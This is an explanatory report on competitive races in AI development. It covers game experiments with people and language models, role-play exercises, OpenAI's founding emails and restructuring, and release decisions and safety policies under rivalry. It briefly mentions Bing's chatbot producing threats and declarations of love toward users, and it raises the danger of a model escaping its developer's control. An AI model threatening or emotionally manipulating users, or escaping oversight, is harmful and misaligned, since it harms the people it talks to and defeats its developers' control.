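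Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. In the example with D = 100, guaranteeing the follower about 45% of the value would remove the suicide region. Monitoring would reduce the pressure to race early on, when each side could see that the other was far from ready, but a follower who saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

The trap becomes worse when each side thinks it is the more careful one. In TIME, Grace pictured a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because someone else might do it less carefully. In Tan's calculation, if a developer puts its own chance of safe success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, with D = 100, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by 10. The developer will then deploy for a prize of any size, and the more it fears catastrophe, the stronger its reason to go first. Both rivals can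 reason this way, even though at least one of them must be wrong about being safer.

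## Experiments in which people and language models race

The mathematical models predict that rivalry lowers safety, but unlike real people, their players calculate perfectly. Researchers can check the prediction by paying people to play a simplified AI race and recording their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with pairs of strangers online, each acting as a company that wants technological supremacy. A month later, a second team gave the same game to language models. Longer role-play exercises, in which teams act as governments and companies, offer looser evidence about what a short game leaves out, such as treaties and espionage.

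### How the race works

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see what the other chose. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more units of the game's currency, whatever the rival does.

| Your earnings for the round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

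The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average race lasts nine rounds and nobody knows which round will be the last. The player with more steps wins a prize of 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 units each.

At the end of the race, a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in it, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which they played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback and keeps the small earnings from each round.

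Here is a five-round race with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 units. Because A played Unsafe in three of five rounds, it has a 60% × 3/5, or 36%, chance of losing everything, and its expected payoff is 69.4 units. B keeps 6.6 units for certain.

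If B had played Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied with 58 units each. B's risk would also have been 36%, giving an expected payoff of 37.1. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the expected payoff would have been 26.7, four times what B got by playing Safe. The prize is so large compared with the other earnings that a player who is slightly behind usually gains by taking a risk to catch up.

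A player who never plays Unsafe is also easy to beat. Against such a player, a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. The expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 if both players always play Safe. A calculating, selfish player would therefore choose some Unsafe play at every risk level, so fear is not needed to explain it. If both players always play Unsafe, however, each can expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, slightly more than if both always played Safe, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

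### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on the game. About 44% came from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered two main predictions, and neither held. They expected more Safe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected players' appetite for risk to matter. Players had chosen beforehand among six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but their choice did not predict how they raced.

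The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its higher rate of Unsafe play is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in an analysis that accounts for earlier events in each race. The groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that lower risk made people less careful.

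The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. Patterns found this way can be due to chance, so the analyses need repeating with new players.

The clearest of these patterns is that players respond to their rival's last move. When a player had just played Safe, their odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Part of this may come from differences between pairs, since two people who both like playing Unsafe will look as if they are copying each other. When the analysis accounted for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was just short of statistical significance.

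The finding in the paper's title has less support. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third, but this effect was barely significant, and in only one version of the analysis. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. Unsafe moves also create leads, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

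### What language models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. Most are small, cheap models, so they are a poor guide to their developers' strongest systems. In the two-player game, each model played against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Pham and colleagues give full results by risk level for five of the models. The last row of the table shows the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn most.

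| Share of Unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models played Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while people and the two GPT models hardly changed their play. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, playing Unsafe almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, much as the evolutionary model predicts for those two levels.

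GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but the model chose its moves differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race, and measured how much the predictions relied on each fact. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 4% for GPT-5-nano.

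People also varied much more than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 player and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5 players fit two patterns, in which both sides begin with Safe moves. This uniformity is not very surprising, because sixty runs of one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. But if rival companies relied on the same model for strategic advice, they might all make the same mistake.

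A short instruction changed the models' behaviour far more than the level of risk usually did. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with Unsafe play. An AI agent's behaviour in a race may therefore depend heavily on what its operator tells it.

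Only the two GPT models ran races with more than two players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16% of moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady rise in risk that most of the mathematical models predict as rivals are added, but there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players. With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20% of moves when leading and 33% when last. With a strongly risk-seeking instruction, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because Unsafe moves had put those players in the lead.

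It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also depended on the wording. It never played Unsafe in a story about technology companies, but did so in up to a third of moves in other stories with identical rules. The seven main models did not take this test, so their Safe moves may partly be a reaction to the word "safe". Pham and colleagues describe all their findings as exploratory.

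### Role-play exercises

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the development of very advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams that usually represented the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn covers about two years. Each team divides its research effort between projects and chooses up to two other actions, which range from hiring researchers to blockading Taiwan. Teams can act in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

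When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. Gan's model predicts the opposite, perhaps because each team in the game still has its own conditions for victory. Companies close to the most advanced AI tended to ignore safety until the very end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them in secret.

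The games seldom produced a single winner. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe. If even one system failed, the whole world got a bad ending. Players also resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that the players failed to imagine it and cite the East India Company as a precedent, but the players may have been right.

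These results are recollections, described with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. Facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. Later, the three main facilitators each listed the lessons they remembered and sorted them into groups in a discussion led by a fourth author. The same three people had helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and wrote the paper with him, as they acknowledge. They had also designed the game so that companies would outrun governments unless governments acted early, so the rules partly explain why companies usually did. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gave the project too much weight by presenting it as validating alarm about runaway competition.

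The players' refusal to delay deployment is more surprising, because many of them worked on AI risk or were training to. But people who have spent hours on a game want to see how it ends, and unlike a company, they don't have to live with what they release once the game is over.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version of the game, lists education and raising awareness among its aims. Measurement was never the game's main purpose. The charity that now owns it has since developed another game, about AI in science, and SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announced a session on the new game with experts from Google DeepMind and a British government research agency. Such games can help officials notice options and dangers they had missed, even if the games cannot show how likely any of these are.

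### What the games can show about companies

The games are better evidence of how people behave once they are in a race than of whether AI companies are in one. Every player in the July experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play the rivalry caused. People playing alone might also have chosen Unsafe often, since it pays more in every round. The players were individuals competing for £2, who could not talk to each other or make agreements and had no regulator.

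In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, like a product recall that ruins one company. People still played Unsafe more than half the time. A company has even less reason to be careful when part of the harm would fall on the public, so the experiment may understate the danger in this respect.

In other respects the experiment may overstate it. A losing player gets the same amount whether the winner's technology works or fails, which would be the maximum level of enmity in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. People who run AI companies presumably prefer a rival's safe success to a catastrophe that would also harm them. The experiment also protects the player who comes second. With a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who always plays Unsafe, finishing half a step behind in a nine-round race earns 16.6 units, while tying earns 6.8 on average. Coming second would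 not protect a company from a catastrophe caused by the winner.

The teams in Intelligence Rising did face a shared danger and still went ahead, which suggests that shared danger alone may not be enough to make competitors stop. A controlled experiment could test this by making the setback hit both players, but both would need something substantial to lose. In the race worked through above, sharing A's 36% risk would cost B an average of only 2.4 units, or about 5 pence. The experiment would also need a comparison group that faces the same choices without a rival.

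## OpenAI, founded to keep AI out of one company's hands

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They feared that Google would build very powerful AI first and control it alone. Eleven years later, OpenAI is one of the three companies with the strongest models. Unlike the players in the experiments, OpenAI's founders faced real rivals, and their private messages show why they hurried. Many of these messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. Each side had reason to release the messages that helped its case, so they are a partial record.

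### The fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. A month later, he proposed that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. The five would decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. Musk agreed to the plan, which was meant to keep AI out of Google's control but would have left the hardest decisions to five unelected people.

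Altman's argument assumes that the rival will build AI whatever OpenAI does. Tan's model of preemption makes the same assumption and leaves out the possibility that a new competitor makes the first developer go faster.

Musk was the more alarmed of the two. In February 2016, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Someone who follows that rule will feel close to being overtaken by almost any competitor, which is enough to create a race dynamic under Bostrom's definition.

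The fear soon affected spending. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. Musk eventually gave the nonprofit less than $45 million, and other donors gave more than $90 million, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024). On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000.

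The founders also disagreed, perhaps without noticing, about what spreading power meant. In March 2016, Brockman proposed telling the magazine *Wired* that many AI agents of similar capability could keep any one bad actor in check. This would require many people to have the technology. But in January, Sutskever had written that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, and that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Musk replied "Yup". Under that approach, people could share in the benefits but would still depend on whoever ran the system.

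### "AGI dictatorship"

In June 2017, Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI needed far more computing power. A large cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments, but no single experiment could use the whole cluster, so universities could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, so the smallest cluster needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger.

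Sutskever estimated that one Google group had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. The founders had set out to stop any one company from getting far ahead, but they were now considering how OpenAI could do that itself. Sutskever advised securing "an overwhelming hardware advantage", for example through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras.

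They agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, then fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In his email of 13 September, however, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. The board would then grow to twelve or sixteen members, and his four seats would give him a third or a quarter of the votes.

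However, under Musk's proposal a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block the board's growth. Musk would have appointed four, so he could have kept his majority for as long as he liked.

Sutskever and Brockman raised this danger a week later. They wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and noted his fear that Hassabis might create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, whatever he intended now. They also wrote that Altman's reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

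Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman said he was enthusiastic about remaining a nonprofit. In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and he soon backed a proposal to attach it to his car company, Tesla. He left the board that February.

### The promise to stop competing

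In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

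In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a promise like this would lower enmity between teams. A team that is content to let a careful rival win has no reason to drop its own precautions to get ahead. Brockman had made the same point to Musk in January: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, which weakens the promise. Founders who suspected Hassabis of wanting to rule the world would have been unlikely to call DeepMind value-aligned. Keeping the promise would also combine two leading projects into one, although OpenAI's founders had wanted to prevent a single project from controlling AI.

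OpenAI still has the Charter on its website, but the promise to step aside no longer seems to guide the company. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles for OpenAI's work, and the promise is not among them. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he does not commit OpenAI to a specific trigger or to giving up its own project. Euronews (2026) reported the change as an end to the commitment to step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work and its policy positions.

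### How computing costs changed the company

The founders' estimates of how much money they needed rose quickly. The sums below come from their emails, except the last, which comes from the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's restructuring.

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs | Going from 600 to 5,000 processors |
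| July 2017 | Less than $10 billion | All the hardware needed to build AGI |
| August 2017 | About $100 million | One data centre |
| December 2018 | Billions of dollars a year | Musk's estimate of the cost of competing with Google |
| Around the end of 2025 | $20 billion | One contract with Cerebras |

The Cerebras contract alone is worth twice what Sutskever had expected all the hardware for AGI to cost. Altman, Brockman and another OpenAI director personally own shares in Cerebras, according to the *Report Card*.

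In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, with Altman as chief executive. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited both the cap and the Charter's promise as safeguards against racing. The cap limited investors' returns but did not make OpenAI less dependent on their money.

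Microsoft became the most important of these investors. In 2016, it had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. After Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could leave at any time. OpenAI had been founded as a counterweight to Google but was still buying computing from it in 2018, when Altman was arranging to move that work to Microsoft. Microsoft invested in 2019, and its total investment had reached $13.8 billion by OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

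The nonprofit's power over the company was tested in November 2023, when its directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* recounts a later finding by *The New Yorker* that Sutskever had compiled 70 pages of messages alleging that Altman misled the board about safety protocols.

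Musk had argued in 2017 that the founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual. In 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave, but this worked because almost all of them joined in and a wealthy company was ready to hire them. It also protected the chief executive from the people whose job was to supervise him. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of the chief executive being dismissed again, since the directors who joined afterwards put more pressure on OpenAI to deliver returns.

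### The 2025 restructuring and the 2026 trial

In 2025, Altman thought raising money might be easier for "a fully normal company", but he announced that the nonprofit's board would keep control (Fortune, 2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted a new structure that October. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the corporation, and Microsoft received 27%.

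OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received little if OpenAI succeeded moderately and most of the money if it succeeded enormously. With shares, it gains in proportion to its stake in either case. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the restructured OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

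The Foundation owns 26% of the company but still controls it, because it chooses the directors. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* mistakenly equates the stake with control and concludes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. The *Report Card* makes a better objection, that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine are supposed to restrain the company as Foundation directors while they pursue a higher valuation for it as company directors.

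Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business for their own gain. He asked the court to send up to $150 billion to the charity, undo the for-profit structure, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts (Ruwitch, 2026). The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury of nine found that Musk had filed too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

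The verdict form in The Decoder (2026) shows that the jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict left OpenAI's structure intact without settling the argument about it. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyers had defended the restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, the same rival used to justify founding OpenAI as a nonprofit.

Musk also stood to gain as a competitor, since by then he had his own AI company, xAI. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit an attempt to slow a rival. Musk denied this. Even if that was his motive, his claim that OpenAI broke a charitable promise could still be true.

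### Why so few companies reach the front

OpenAI's need for money reflects the economics of its industry. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than several could. The main reason is that a developer pays the fixed cost of training once per model, however many customers use it.

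Suppose a company must spend $2 billion a year on training to stay at the front. The market has 40 million customers, who each pay $200 a year and cost $100 to serve. That leaves $4 billion a year for training, enough for two companies to break even. Four companies with equal shares would each lose $1 billion a year. If the number of customers grew tenfold, twenty companies could break even. But if competition also raised the cost of staying at the front tenfold, only two could. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition behind the front, where an older or smaller model will do.

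Even a company with enough money may fail to get enough chips, which is why exclusive access to Cerebras attracted OpenAI's founders. This scarcity also makes new ideas less useful to small laboratories. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in 2018 that large companies could copy a published algorithm almost immediately, while its inventors, without scale, could do little with it. He warned that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google for free.

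Companies that already make money elsewhere can fund AI development more easily. Karpathy put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million, excluding computing. That was little more than 1% of the roughly $20 billion that Google's parent company earned that year. OpenAI had to find investors instead, and in February 2026 it was still doing so, in talks with the Japanese investment company SoftBank for another $30 billion.

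The investors are often also suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts business relationships in AI into layers that include capital, hardware, infrastructure, data and models. Microsoft provides OpenAI with at least capital and infrastructure, and also sells its own AI products. Amazon and Google have similar ties to Anthropic, and Google competes with Anthropic directly. Such deals let an unprofitable laboratory buy huge amounts of computing power. They also give a cloud company a share in its competitor's success and some influence over how fast that competitor can grow. Vipra and Korinek worry that a company that dominates one layer may use its position to dominate the next.

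Having few sellers does not prove that any of them has much power over prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a firm may have a large market share because it is efficient. Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Economists often measure it by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. If three laboratories had 30% each and ten had 1% each, the index would be 2,710, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American merger guidelines. If the same thirteen firms were counted as part of a software market ten times larger, they would add only about 27 to its index.

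Looking only at AI models can also hide concentration. Several laboratories may compete for the same customers but depend on the same chip designer or cloud company, which could slow all of them at once.

### Did each new rival spread power?

People who came to distrust OpenAI started rival laboratories that they intended to be better. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders over issues that included how seriously to take safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

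One can read this history as a success. In 2017, Google had more than 150 times as many processors as OpenAI, by Sutskever's estimate. At the end of 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Microsoft then invested billions, and OpenAI caught up. By the time it released ChatGPT in 2022, its former employees had already started Anthropic, another serious competitor. Without OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might not exist, and Google might now have the strongest models to itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed in November 2026, argues more generally that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

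The history is good evidence that a large early lead in AI need not last. It also counts against natural monopoly so far, since investors have paid for several companies to train frontier models at the same time. Customers and employees who dislike one company's terms can go to another.

The case is weaker for power over the public. OpenAI caught up with Google by allying itself with Microsoft, another of the world's richest companies, and came to depend on it. A few people who already knew one another founded most of the new laboratories. Musk, who wrote in 2016 that no one company or person should control AI, has since merged xAI with SpaceX, his rocket company. Citizens who use none of these companies' products cannot influence them by switching to a competitor, so they must rely on courts, legislatures and officials such as the attorneys general who set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring.

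New laboratories may also have made the contest faster. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, attributes a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models to the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic. In most of the mathematical models, extra teams also raise the risk of an accident. The founders of a new laboratory can accept that finding and still go ahead if they believe their own team is safer than the ones already racing. OpenAI's founders believed their team was safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came to believe theirs was safer than OpenAI.

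## Release decisions and safety rules under competition

A developer that fears a rival can release a product sooner, test it for less time or relax its own safety rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each done at least one of these since 2022, but not necessarily because of rivals. Two companies may act in the same week because one provoked the other, or because both were responding to the same customers or the same law. The most useful evidence comes from people inside a company who named a rival as their reason, especially if they did so before the decision rather than when defending it later.

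### ChatGPT and the responses to it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while preparing a much stronger model, GPT-4, for the following year. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that another company would release a chatbot first, and that in mid-November they told staff to turn an older model into one. It went online 13 days later. Although the newspaper's sources were anonymous, they described the motive as well as the timing, so their account is fairly strong evidence that fear of rivals hurried the release.

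At least one rival, Anthropic, was holding back at the time. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, later explaining that it did not want to speed up AI progress. Such restraint cannot reassure competitors who don't know about it, which is also why secrecy undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Google had chatbots but had not released them to the public, partly because it feared for its reputation. According to The New York Times, its management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022. In January 2023 the newspaper described a company presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, one day before Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used an OpenAI model. The presentation is better evidence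 that competition affected Google's release decisions than the timing of the announcements, because Google was preparing its response to ChatGPT when it decided to accept more risk. The one-day gap proves little, since companies plan such events well ahead.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted Google to react, and told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Within days, Bing was producing threats and declarations of love in long conversations, and Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation. More testing would probably have revealed the fault. But Microsoft had a small share of a very profitable search market, so it had a reason to hurry whether or not Google was about to release anything.

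### What forecasters expected GPT-4 to set off

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, has a section on "acceleration risk", OpenAI's term for the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this danger as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity or the way of selling access, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI published neither the size of these predicted effects nor the signs it had asked about, so outsiders cannot compare the forecasts with what happened.

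OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting another six months. On launch day, Microsoft revealed that some of the public had already been using an early version of the model through Bing for five weeks.

OpenAI doubted that quiet launches help much when a model offers new abilities that anyone can use. It had introduced ChatGPT, one such model, as a "research preview" with little publicity. In a separate analysis, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect international stability mainly by raising demand for competing products in other countries.

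OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental, and a forecast is weaker evidence than an observed response. But the exercise shows that OpenAI took seriously the possibility that its release would speed up its rivals. It went ahead with the release after forecasters had told it that waiting longer would reduce this effect.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Frontier developers publish safety policies in which they list the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards they would then apply. OpenAI revised its own policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025 and added an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI attached four conditions:

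- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for the exception is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents less harm but still hinders legitimate scientists. The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because every badly controlled model adds its own danger. A strict reading of the overall-risk condition would rule out relaxing safeguards in that case, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

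To illustrate the last condition, suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 61% if the other conditions allowed it, but not to 59%. If every other developer adopted the same rule, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful company, which would then set the standard for the whole industry.

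Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the exception included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The exception shows that OpenAI thought a rival's behaviour could be a good reason to lower its safeguards, but not that it has ever lowered them. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce any adjustment, outsiders will know when a rival has caused one.

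### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

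On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Its remaining promises to delay a model because of catastrophic risk depend on its competitors.

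| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
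| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

None of these promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic may still choose to delay in that case, but it no longer promises to. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, and its promise to match careful competitors resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy.

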